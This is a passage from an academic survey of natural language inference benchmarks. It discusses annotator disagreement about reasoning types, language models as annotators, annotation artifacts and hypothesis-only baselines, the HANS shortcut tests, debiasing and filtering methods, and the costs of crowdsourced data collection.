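Low agreement might only mean that the annotators needed more expertise. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) came close to testing this in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. They studied Adversarial NLI, whose crowd workers wrote hypotheses meant to fool a then-current model. One annotator with a decade of experience in linguistics and NLI designed a labelling scheme and applied it to all 3,200 development pairs. The scheme has 40 tags, arranged hierarchically under broad headings such as numerical, reference and reasoning, and a tag applies only if the phenomenon contributes to the answer.

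A single example can require several kinds of reasoning. In one pair, the premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remakes a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The gold label is entailment, but a reader has to notice that the title refers to two films, know that the writer was working in 2019, and subtract each release year from 2019. The expert tagged the pair for outside facts, numbers, ages and wordplay.

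The work took several hundred hours. A second annotator, with five years of linguistic training, practised on 40 pairs and discussed them with the first, then took about 20 hours to tag 200 pairs, or about six minutes a pair. At that rate, tagging all 433,000 pairs in MNLI would take someone with graduate-level training about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

Scoring a model doesn't require reasoning labels on the whole of MNLI. Labelling the 20,000 development pairs would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains large models. The time needed is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for evaluation. However, if taxonomic pairs are as rare as in the TaxiNLI sample, a year's work would find only about 38 of them.

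Expert annotators also often disagreed. Their average kappa was 0.34 for the broad tags and 0.29 for the finer ones. The two experts gave an average of 5.6 and 6.5 tags per pair, with only 2.8 in common. Williams, Thrush and Kiela put more emphasis on raw agreement, which they report as 92% for the broad tags and 75% for the finer ones.

Those two percentages appear to be swapped. Measured against the first expert's tags, the second expert's precision and recall on the broad tags averaged only 0.64, and both would be much higher if the experts had agreed 92% of the time on such common tags. Rare tags, however, produce high raw agreement almost automatically. The experts hardly ever used the tag for classical logical forms, so they agreed on it 99% of the time, but with a kappa close to zero.

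Results by tag can also mislead when the tags are spread unevenly across a dataset. The strongest model in the study, a version of RoBERTa, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.52 on numerical pairs and 0.41 to 0.45 on the other four kinds of inference. A good part of this apparent strength in arithmetic comes from the concentration of numerical pairs in the first round of the dataset. Workers wrote the dataset in three rounds, each against newer models, and numerical pairs make up 41% of the first round and 20% of the third. In the first round, the model did about as well on numerical pairs (0.72) as on basic inferences such as negation (0.73). In the third, which workers wrote to fool this same model, it did worst on numerical pairs, at 0.20.

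### When readers reason differently

Disagreement about the reasoning an example needs starts with disagreement about its label. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied 450 MNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The pairs came from those on which only three of the original five annotators agreed, about 16% of the development pairs from genres seen in training, so the sample is harder than MNLI as a whole. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types under three headings: uncertain meaning, gaps in the instructions, and annotators' habits.

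In one example, the premise is that a park opened in 1935 and "was given Corbett's name after India became independent", and the hypothesis is that the park used to be named after Corbett. Of 100 people, 36 chose entailment, 34 neutral and 30 contradiction. "Used to" suggests that the park has since changed its name, which the premise doesn't support. Someone who ignores that suggestion will say the hypothesis is true because the park was named after Corbett at some point. The answer also depends on whether the reader has in mind the present or a time before 1935.

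A pair like this has no settled answer or reasoning type. One reader judges it by what a phrase implies, and another by the order of events. An evaluator could label it as pragmatic or temporal reasoning, but a model's failure on it would be poor evidence about its ability at either.

Other cases result from habit. If a hypothesis adds a minor detail, such as "said the report", most people ignore it. In one such pair, 97 of 100 people chose entailment, though strictly the premise doesn't mention a report. Jiang and de Marneffe thought sorting these causes required experts. They did the sorting themselves, both having graduate training in linguistics, and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.69. That is much higher than the figures for reasoning types, perhaps because their categories describe features of a pair that invite disagreement, without specifying how a person reaches an answer.

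Better instructions help somewhat. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave 100 pairs to nine graduate students in three teams, with different guidelines or none. With SNLI's guidelines, agreement was 72 on pairs the researchers had judged clear-cut and 52 on pairs they had judged controversial. More careful guidelines raised the first figure to 77 but left the second almost unchanged at 53. With no guidelines, both were much lower. The experiment was small, but it suggests that some disagreement comes from the pairs themselves and that clearer guidelines won't remove it.

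Even when people agree on the answer, they often give different reasons for it. *LiTEx* took 1,002 SNLI pairs, each with three explanations written by crowd workers, and an annotator sorted the explanations into eight types. In 61% of the pairs, explanations for the same label fell into more than one type. The share was 78% for entailments, 57% for contradictions and 48% for neutral pairs, where people mostly point out that the premise doesn't mention something.

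Explanations were far easier to sort by reasoning type than pairs. Two annotators using the LiTEx scheme reached a kappa of 0.86, nearly four times the TaxiNLI figure. The comparison is rough, since LiTEx allows one type per explanation and TaxiNLI allows any number per pair. But it fits the idea that much of the disagreement arises because a pair has no single reasoning type. Once someone has written "these two cities are far apart", other people can see that the reasoning is spatial.

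The 61% may exaggerate how differently people think. In one example, the premise describes a person standing outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One worker wrote that being with a pile implies being near it, which counts as semantic. Another wrote that if the person is with the pile, they are near it, which counts as inferential knowledge. These two explanations look like the same thought. People may also have several reasons and write down only one. The SNLI explanations were written after the labels, so they may be justifications more than records of anyone's reasoning.

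Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, avoided the last problem by using two sets of MNLI pairs whose annotators chose a label and explained it at the same time. They compared four annotators in each set. When all four chose the same label, any two of them gave the same type of reason 76% of the time in one set and 62% in the other, so annotators can agree on a label for different reasons.

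The annotators also differed in the kinds of knowledge they relied on. In one set, a single annotator used inferential knowledge (norms, customs and likely causes) in 54% of explanations, while two others working on the same pairs did so in 20% and 16%. If researchers had hired only the first annotator to label the data by reasoning type, most of the examples would have seemed to need inferential knowledge.

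Hong and colleagues also found that people who gave the same type of reason tended to choose the same label, more so than people who chose the same label tended to give the same type of reason. This is partly because some types in the scheme nearly determine the label. For example, people who say that the premise doesn't mention something mostly choose neutral. Hong and colleagues recommend recording reasoning types when building a dataset and using them to divide up test sets. This may be workable if each pair can have several types, recorded with the share of people who used each.

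A stricter option is to keep only the pairs for which every annotator's reasoning falls into the same type. In the LiTEx sample, this leaves 389 of 1,002 pairs, and the share of entailments drops from 34% to 20% while the share of neutral pairs rises from 33% to 44%. The remaining labels would be more trustworthy, but they would cover the easier and more stereotyped part of the dataset.

### Language models as annotators

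Language models can now label text for a tiny fraction of what an expert costs. A model could label all the pairs in MNLI by the reasoning each one needs, and an evaluator could keep only the useful pairs. That would solve the problem if cost were the only obstacle.

LiTEx, a 2025 paper, provides the most direct evidence, and its results are not encouraging. It tested several models on sorting human explanations into the eight types, giving them the definitions and two examples of each. GPT-4o got 58% right and DeepSeek-v3 53%. GPT-3.5 got 31%, about the same as always choosing the most common type. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 70% after fine-tuning on half of the labelled explanations. Labelling a pair without an explanation is harder, because the model has to work out the reasoning first.

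A broader test in the same year, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), covered five datasets in three specialist domains, none of them about reasoning types in NLI. The best models did worse than human experts. Step-by-step reasoning and voting over several attempts helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy, but having several models discuss each item improved it.

The models in LiTEx are now well behind the best available, so 58% should not be taken as a limit. A current model could well match the trained annotator on explanations, where people agree and so there is a definite answer to match.

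Better models may not help as much with bare pairs. If two careful people label the same pair differently, one as spatial reasoning and the other as world knowledge, and both are right about how they reached the answer, the pair has no single correct label. A model could still apply one definition consistently to 433,000 pairs. This would remove the noise of changing annotators, which would be very useful for comparing two systems on the same test. But the model's own biases would then determine what counted as spatial, much as a single human annotator's would.

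Models may be more useful for collecting many reasons per pair than for choosing one label. Collecting three explanations per pair from people is expensive, but a model can write twenty. In LiTEx, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3.3 wrote explanations with the eight types as a guide. By a rough geometric measure of similarity, the models' explanations covered at least one of the human ones for 56% to 65% of pairs, but all of them for only 11% to 18%. Without the list of types, they covered all the human explanations for 4% of pairs or fewer. So the models of that time usually missed some of the ways people had reasoned, even when the list prompted them to look for different ones.

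## Right answers reached without the reasoning

A reasoning label records which skill a person would use to answer a sentence pair, but a model may get the same answer from annotation artifacts, the clues that workers left in the wording of their hypotheses. If it does, its score for negation or causal reasoning partly measures how well it has learned the workers' writing habits.

### How the writing task leaves clues

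Crowdworkers who have to write a true, a possible and a false sentence about one caption after another soon settle on shortcuts. They make the caption vaguer to get a true sentence, add a reason or a detail to get a possible one, and deny something to get a false one. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates all three with an SNLI caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence is that at least three people are on the dock. The possible one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one is that she is not taking money for them.

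SNLI's instructions probably encouraged these habits. For a sentence about two dogs in a field, the example of entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and the neutral example included some puppies and a purpose, "to catch a stick". In the corpus, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of neutral. Nobody asked the workers where they got their ideas, so the connection is a plausible guess.

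Some words in a hypothesis nearly determine its label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that 99.7% of SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, as are 93% of those containing "cats", perhaps because so many of the captioned photos show dogs. Hypotheses with "vacation" are neutral 91% of the time, and those with "outdoors" are entailments 79% of the time. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) noticed that three of the ten most common giveaway words for contradiction refer to sleep. Most captions describe an activity, and a worker can contradict nearly any activity by writing that the person is asleep.

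A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine or more words, whereas 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

MNLI has similar but weaker clues. "Nobody" appears with the contradiction label 77% of the time, and "There are no" 92% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most telling words are fairly rare, because workers had many different habits. Deleting a short list of these words would therefore not remove the clues from either dataset.

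### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

To measure how well the clues predict the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a text without reading the text, so this hypothesis-only baseline should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is correct about 35% of the time. They used fastText, a simple program that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, 53.9% of MNLI's pairs from genres seen in training, and 52.3% of those from genres not seen in training.

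Blind guessing gets a third of the pairs right, so the classifier's score of about two thirds on SNLI doesn't mean that two thirds of the pairs need no reasoning. If the classifier identified the label with certainty on some pairs and guessed on the rest, it would have to identify it on about half of SNLI and 31% of MNLI. Stronger classifiers score higher. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, reached 70.1% on SNLI by giving BERT only the hypotheses. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached 61.7% on MNLI with a version of Google's T5, so fastText had missed a good part of the label information in the MNLI hypotheses.

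Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had got wrong. They trained three leading models of the time on both sentences and scored them on each part (the MNLI figures are for genres seen in training):

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
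| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. Newer models still do worse on the hard part of the SNLI test set, though the gap is smaller. RoBERTa scored 91.7% on the whole test set and 82.7% on the hard part when Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested it.

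The gap probably overstates somewhat how much the models rely on artifacts. The hard part contains only pairs that fastText got wrong, and some of those will have doubtful labels or be difficult for anyone. A model that ignored the premise completely would do very badly on the hard part, but these models got more than half of it right, so they were clearly using the premise some of the time.

### The same test on ten datasets

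Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only classifier on ten NLI datasets. People had written hypotheses to fit a label in only two of them, SNLI and MNLI. In five others, people judged pairs that researchers had assembled, and researchers converted the remaining three automatically from datasets for other tasks.

| Dataset | How the pairs were made | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
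| SNLI | written to fit a label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | written to fit a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | converted | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | converted | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
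| DPR | converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Poliak and colleagues' classifier beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with by far the largest gain on SNLI. That fits the idea that the clues come mainly from asking people to write hypotheses to fit a given label. But the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on SICK, one of those four. It scored 0.625, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports the explanation based on size, because it shows that SICK's hypotheses do contain clues, which Poliak and colleagues' classifier did not find in 10,000 pairs.

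Workers' habits are only one reason a classifier can guess a label from the hypothesis alone. Many SPR hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient, and a classifier can use general knowledge to label "Experts were sentient" as true and the same claim about a campaign as false. In FN+, software produced the hypotheses by swapping words in existing sentences, and some came out ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". Most of the ungrammatical hypotheses are not entailed, so a classifier can use grammar to guess the label. The problem remains when a language model replaces the workers, as *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found for hypotheses written by GPT-4 and two other models.

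### When a word counts as an artifact

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed a strict standard for a clean dataset. In a competency problem, no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. For NLI with three balanced labels, each label should occur in a third of the pairs that contain "cat", and the same should hold for every other word. The reason is that the meaning of a sentence lies in how its words combine. A model that has learned that "cat" means contradiction has learned a habit of the workers rather than anything about language.

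Real data never match this exactly, so Gardner and colleagues use a statistical test to decide when a departure is too large to be chance. If a word appears n times and goes with one label in a share p of those cases, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is how far the proportion typically departs from its expected value by chance, and z is the actual departure divided by that amount. Suppose a word appears in 1,000 SNLI examples and 50% of them are labeled contradiction, compared with an expected third. The typical chance departure is √(0.333 × 0.667/1,000), or about 0.015. The actual departure is 0.167, so z is about 11.

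Because SNLI has about 28,000 different words, some would appear to be linked to a label by chance under an ordinary threshold. Gardner and colleagues used a stricter one, a z of about 5, which kept the chance of even one false positive to at most 1%. They found a very large number of words above it, including "for" and "to", which lean towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment. Earlier studies missed these words because they looked for the most lopsided ones, and a common word can be a reliable clue even if it leans only slightly towards one label.

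Larger datasets also show more artifacts because z grows with the square root of n when the bias stays the same. A word that goes with one label 50% of the time reaches a z of 5 after 200 appearances. A word at 40% needs 1,250 appearances, and one at 35% needs 20,000. A small dataset might have the same slight biases, but neither a statistician nor a model could tell them from noise. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI's training data, far fewer words crossed the threshold.

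Collecting more data in the same way does not average the bias out. Gardner and colleagues model a worker who thinks of sentences without bias but sometimes discards one because a word doesn't seem to suit the label. With two labels, suppose the worker keeps every sentence that pairs "amazing" with the positive label and discards a share r of those that pair it with the negative label. For every positive sentence, the worker then keeps 1 − r negative ones, so the positive share of sentences containing "amazing" is 1/(2 − r). That is 50% if r is 0 and 67% if r is a half. The share depends only on r, not on how many sentences the worker writes. Gardner and colleagues do not think people actually work like this, but the model describes the result well enough.

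Hiring more workers helps if their biases differ, because the biases partly cancel. SNLI had about 2,500 workers, but they all read the same example about dogs in the instructions, which may have given them similar biases.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models absorb these slight biases by giving single-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For the words most strongly tied to a label, the model gave that label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than for the least tied words. The difference was 2 points for a model fine-tuned on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data. This is only rough support for the idea that larger training sets teach more shortcuts, because the two models had different designs and one-word inputs are very unnatural.

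### Shortcuts that use both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect a pattern that involves the premise. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI. They copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance on these data, but a model that reads the premise can get every example right without reasoning. They found a milder case in the real SNLI data. When they gave BERT the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the pairs that had been hard for the hypothesis-only model. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Children near a camera in photo captions are usually smiling, so the model could guess contradiction.

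McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a broader shortcut of this type, in which a model answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They had good reason to expect models to learn it, since 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data fit the rule and only 261 break it. Of the pairs that break it, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could treat these as exceptions for negation and keep the rule.

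Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, and they generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible, since a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" just for being odd. The labels are only entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. They then tested four models trained on MNLI. BERT, the strongest, scored 84% on MNLI itself and had these results on HANS:

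| Rule: the premise entails | Example where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

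BERT answered entailment almost every time, so its average over all six cells was about 55%, close to what guessing would give. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The other three models scored between 1% and 11% where the rules fail.

HANS is hard for people too. Mechanical Turk workers got 76% right, but their accuracy was almost the same on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not following the rule. Three linguists got 97%.

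### What a shortcut does to a capability score

Artifacts inflate overall accuracy, but they are a bigger problem when an evaluator compares kinds of reasoning, because some kinds have much stronger clues than others. If 70 of 100 negation pairs are contradictions, 15 are entailments and 15 are neutral, a program that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" scores 70% without modeling how negation works.

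Now suppose a real model can reason its way to the answer on half of these negation pairs and uses the rule on the others. It will score 50% plus 70% of the remaining half, or 85%. Give the same model 100 spatial pairs with balanced labels and no clues, and suppose it can again reason through half of them. It has to guess among the three labels on the rest, so it will score about 67%. An evaluator will conclude that the model is much better at negation than at spatial reasoning, although it is equally good at both.

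Subtracting the shortcut's score shows how often a model reasons only if the model uses the shortcut on all the other pairs. Suppose the rule alone scores 70% on the negation pairs. A model that reasons through half of them and applies the rule to the rest will score 85%, which is half of the distance from 70% to 100%, so the correction gives the right figure. If the model instead guesses evenly among the three labels on the rest, it will score about 67%, and the correction will give it less than zero. To interpret the score, the evaluator would already need to know how the model got its answers, which the score was meant to measure.

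Averaging the accuracy over the three labels is a better remedy. The program that follows the rule then gets 100% on contradictions and 0% on the other two labels, for an average of 33%. But two thirds of the average then depends on 30 pairs. Averaging also corrects only for a model's tendency to favour one label, and a model may still tell the other two apart by sentence length or by words such as "because".

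The numbers in this example are invented, and the real imbalance is smaller, at 48% contradictions, if one counts every kind of negation in MNLI's development pairs. Particular words lean much further, however, and they often belong to just the kinds of reasoning that an evaluator would want to score. Liu, Zheng and colleagues' counts include these:

| Kind of reasoning | Words in the hypothesis | Dataset | Commonest label | Share with that label |
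|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "never" | MNLI | contradiction | 79% |
| Categories | "animal" | SNLI | entailment | 69% |
| Quantity | "Several" | MNLI | entailment | 55% |
| Superlatives | "the most popular" | MNLI | neutral | 79% |
| Cause | "because he was" | MNLI | neutral | 78% |

These clues come from lists of the words and phrases most strongly associated with one label, so other ways of expressing negation or cause will have weaker associations. Still, the clues vary in strength and do not all favour the same label, so the shortcut would raise scores for some capabilities more than others. It may partly explain why BERT and RoBERTa handled negation easily in *TaxiNLI*, where negation pairs tend to be labelled contradiction.

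A dataset builder also cannot simply remove the words that predict the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the answer, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that the answer depends on but that do not determine it alone. Negation words are the second kind. A test of negation needs them, so the builder has to balance the labels among the examples that contain them. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) adds that a word can meet the standard that Gardner and colleagues propose, being uninformative on its own because its labels are perfectly balanced, and still change the answer whenever someone adds or deletes it. This is ideal for a negation test, and templates can produce it by pairing examples that share their wording but have different answers.

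### Whether trained models use the leak

A hypothesis-only classifier can use a leak in the data, but that does not prove that a model trained on both sentences does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and kept the hypothesis the same. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, and the new one has her riding it through the Sahara.

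A RoBERTa model trained on both premise and hypothesis got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs right. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept giving the old label and failed on nearly all of them, so RoBERTa must have been using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger rightly conclude that a strong hypothesis-only result is a warning sign, not proof that a model ignores the premise. Still, 73% is well below the 91% RoBERTa scored on the ordinary test set, and its accuracy was only 42% when the rewriting turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Unclear rewritten pairs may explain some of the drop, since the second annotator's agreement was good but not perfect (a kappa of 0.78).

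Elazar and colleagues tested models without rewriting any examples. They paired each hypothesis with a premise taken at random from another example, which nearly always makes neutral the right answer. They looked only at cases where the model had first answered entailment or contradiction, and counted how often its answer changed. Twelve models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answers in 47% to 82% of these cases. In the rest, they still answered entailment or contradiction even though the premise was unrelated. Models fine-tuned on RTE, where the hypothesis-only baseline scores only about 10 points above always choosing the most common label, changed their answers in 97% to 100% of cases.

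However, how much one part of the input reveals about the answer doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave. Reading comprehension models also changed their answers more than 95% of the time, even though the questions alone reveal a great deal. A model can also pass this test by using word overlap, because two random sentences share few words. The test doesn't work for SNLI, where two captions about "a man" may seem to describe the same person. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 random SNLI pairs by hand, neutral was the right answer for only 70%.

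More recent work on SNLI supports the same conclusion. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa premises with no useful information. RoBERTa scored 23 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it did worse than chance, as expected of a model that follows misleading clues.

Models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning, can have the same problem. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the swapped MNLI pairs with no examples in the prompt, but on only 62% with three examples of each label, although its ordinary accuracy went up. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had seen MNLI in training and memorised some answers. Flan-T5-XL, a large model from the same period, changed its answer 99% of the time. Both models are very old, so these percentages do not carry over to current ones.

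This evidence shows that most of the models use the premise, but it is a much weaker defence of the data. Models relied on the hypothesis in anywhere from under 1% to more than half of cases, depending on the model, the training data and the prompt. An evaluator who has only a negation score from MNLI can't tell where in that range a model falls.

### Filtering and debiasing

The more practical reply is to remove the artifacts from the model or the data. Adding counterexamples to the training set works well against a known shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, with no loss on MNLI. When they held back some templates from training, BERT reached 97% on one held-back template where the shortcut fails but stayed at 0% on passive sentences. Elazar and colleagues added pairs with swapped premises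 to MNLI's training data. T5-large then changed its answer in 99.7% of cases, up from 71.5%, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%.

Other methods need no new examples. Zhang and colleagues gave each training pair a weight of roughly 1/P, where P is the probability that a hypothesis-only model assigns to the right label. A pair counts for about 1.1 if P is 90% and about 10 if P is 10%. On SNLI, accuracy on the hard pairs rose slightly, from 73.8% to 75.4%, and accuracy on the easy ones fell from 93.5% to 80.7%. On MNLI, a similar setting narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy on both kinds of pair. The models did somewhat better on other datasets, which suggests that they had learned a little more about meaning. A recent version of this idea, in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), does not lower accuracy on SNLI.

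For a capability score, though, the test pairs matter more than the training method. If 70 of 100 test pairs with negation are contradictions, an evaluator testing someone else's model cannot rule out that it predicts contradiction from the negation alone, however carefully other people train their own models. The remedy then has to be filtering the test set.

Gururangan and colleagues doubted that filtering would be simple. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will mostly appear in neutral and entailed pairs and become a clue to those labels instead. Filtering also removes examples that require real inference, such as knowing that a dog is an animal, because a word like "animal" can give away the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues more generally that too little balancing leaves spurious clues in the data, while too much removes meaningful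 information.

Choosing sentence pairs more carefully can reduce the number of single words that predict a label. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected because a model's confidence in the correct label varied during training. After balancing the subset's labels, they found far fewer words tied to a label than in a random sample of the same size. But their test checks only single words, so it would miss cues such as overlap between the two sentences or the combination of "crying" and "camera".

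A stricter filter can leave too few test pairs to measure each kind of reasoning precisely. Liu, Zheng and colleagues deleted every SNLI training pair whose hypothesis contained a word or short phrase that appeared with one label more than a set share of the time. With the cutoff at 80%, about two thirds of the pairs remained, but the retrained models still scored 21 to 31 points higher on easy test pairs than on hard ones. With the cutoff at 50%, only 4% remained. If the same filter kept the same share of SNLI's 10,000 test pairs, 400 would remain. Spread evenly over the 17 kinds of reasoning in *LoNLI*, that is about 23 pairs each, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

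## Changing or extending how crowdsourced data are collected

When filtering leaves about 23 test pairs for each kind of reasoning, whether researchers can practically collect more depends on the dataset's extensibility, which is how easily they can add a capability, or harder examples of one it already covers, without starting again. Tarunesh and colleagues consider extensibility an essential property of a benchmark, and they consider TaxiNLI hard to extend because its annotators need so much training. SNLI and MNLI, which have no reasoning labels, are even harder to extend.

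### What one more capability costs

Suppose a researcher wants to add 250 pairs about time to MNLI, enough for a margin of error of about 5 points at 80% accuracy. She would have to recruit and test new workers, give them a prompt, pay others to validate the labels, and find someone to mark which pairs need reasoning about time. For SNLI she would also need new premises, since its captions rarely involve time.

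Suppose a researcher keeps the original prompt and 5% of the new pairs need reasoning about quantity or time, which is roughly the share suggested by the tagging of MNLI's development pairs. She would need 5,000 pairs to find 250, and more if she wanted only pairs about time. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, paid 30 to 40 cents for each written hypothesis, so writing 5,000 would cost $1,500 to $2,000. Four extra labels on each of the 250 useful pairs would add less than $200.

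Sorting the pairs costs far more than writing them. Expert tagging of Adversarial NLI took six minutes a pair, and at that rate 5,000 pairs would take 500 hours. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) valued a linguist's time at $40 an hour, which would bring the cost to $20,000. Deciding only whether a pair involves time would be quicker, but even at one minute each, the sorting would cost about $3,300, more than the writing.

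Asking workers to write sentences about time would produce more examples that involve time, but workers would still decide how each sentence refers to time and whether the answer depends on it.

### Paying workers to label pairs instead of writing them

Vania and colleagues tested whether researchers could collect data without asking workers to write hypotheses. Labelling an existing sentence pair should take less time than writing a hypothesis, so the same budget should buy more pairs. Workers who only label also can't introduce their writing habits into the data.

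They compared three ways of making pairs. In the baseline, workers followed MNLI's procedure with premises from news stories and Wikipedia. In one alternative, software searched the same sources for sentences similar to each premise and ranked the matches by shared words, subjects and names, among other features. In the other, software took English Wikipedia sentences that had a near-equivalent in German, French, Indonesian, Japanese or Czech, and translated the foreign sentence into English. Workers labelled the automatic pairs for 15 to 17.5 cents each. Methods using the same source had equal budgets ($1,791 for news and $1,445 for Wikipedia). The baseline produced about 3,000 pairs and each alternative about twice as many.

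The extra pairs didn't help. RoBERTa averaged 56.6% over nine NLI test sets after fine-tuning on the written news pairs, compared with 52.8% for the matched news pairs. With Wikipedia text, it averaged 53.6% for written pairs, 53.8% for matched pairs and 48.7% for translated pairs. Vania and colleagues also used each dataset as preliminary training for five other language tasks. The written pairs hardly changed RoBERTa's average score, and the automatic ones lowered it by 4 to 5 points. They concluded that writing is still the best method known, though their subtitle calls it "the best of bad options".

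The automatic pairs also had their own shortcut, word overlap. In the matched news pairs, premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their words when the label was entailment and about 22% otherwise. The gap was much smaller in the written news pairs, 24% against 18%. Some matched pairs also brought back the problem that photo captions were meant to avoid in SNLI. "Its flowers are pale yellow to white and spherical" contradicts "Its flowers are funnel-shaped and pink to white" only if both sentences describe the same plant, and the pair doesn't show whether they do.

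The method could also help researchers test each kind of reasoning separately, though Vania and colleagues did not try this. Because the pairs exist before they are labelled, a researcher could search for sentences that differ in a date or a quantity and pay to label only those. Such pairs are hard to find, however. Bowman and Dahl point out that for tasks that need two related texts, there is often no natural source of text that efficiently isolates the behaviour of interest. For example, two newspaper sentences that differ in a date usually differ in several other ways too.

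*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) still had workers write sentences, but gave them aids, such as a sentence to start from. Workers took three to four minutes a prompt under all five procedures, so the aids saved no time, and the data were no better for training models. But starting from a given sentence largely removed MNLI's strong link between negation and contradiction, and no new strong link replaced it. That would make a model's score on negation much easier to interpret.

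### Linguists in the loop

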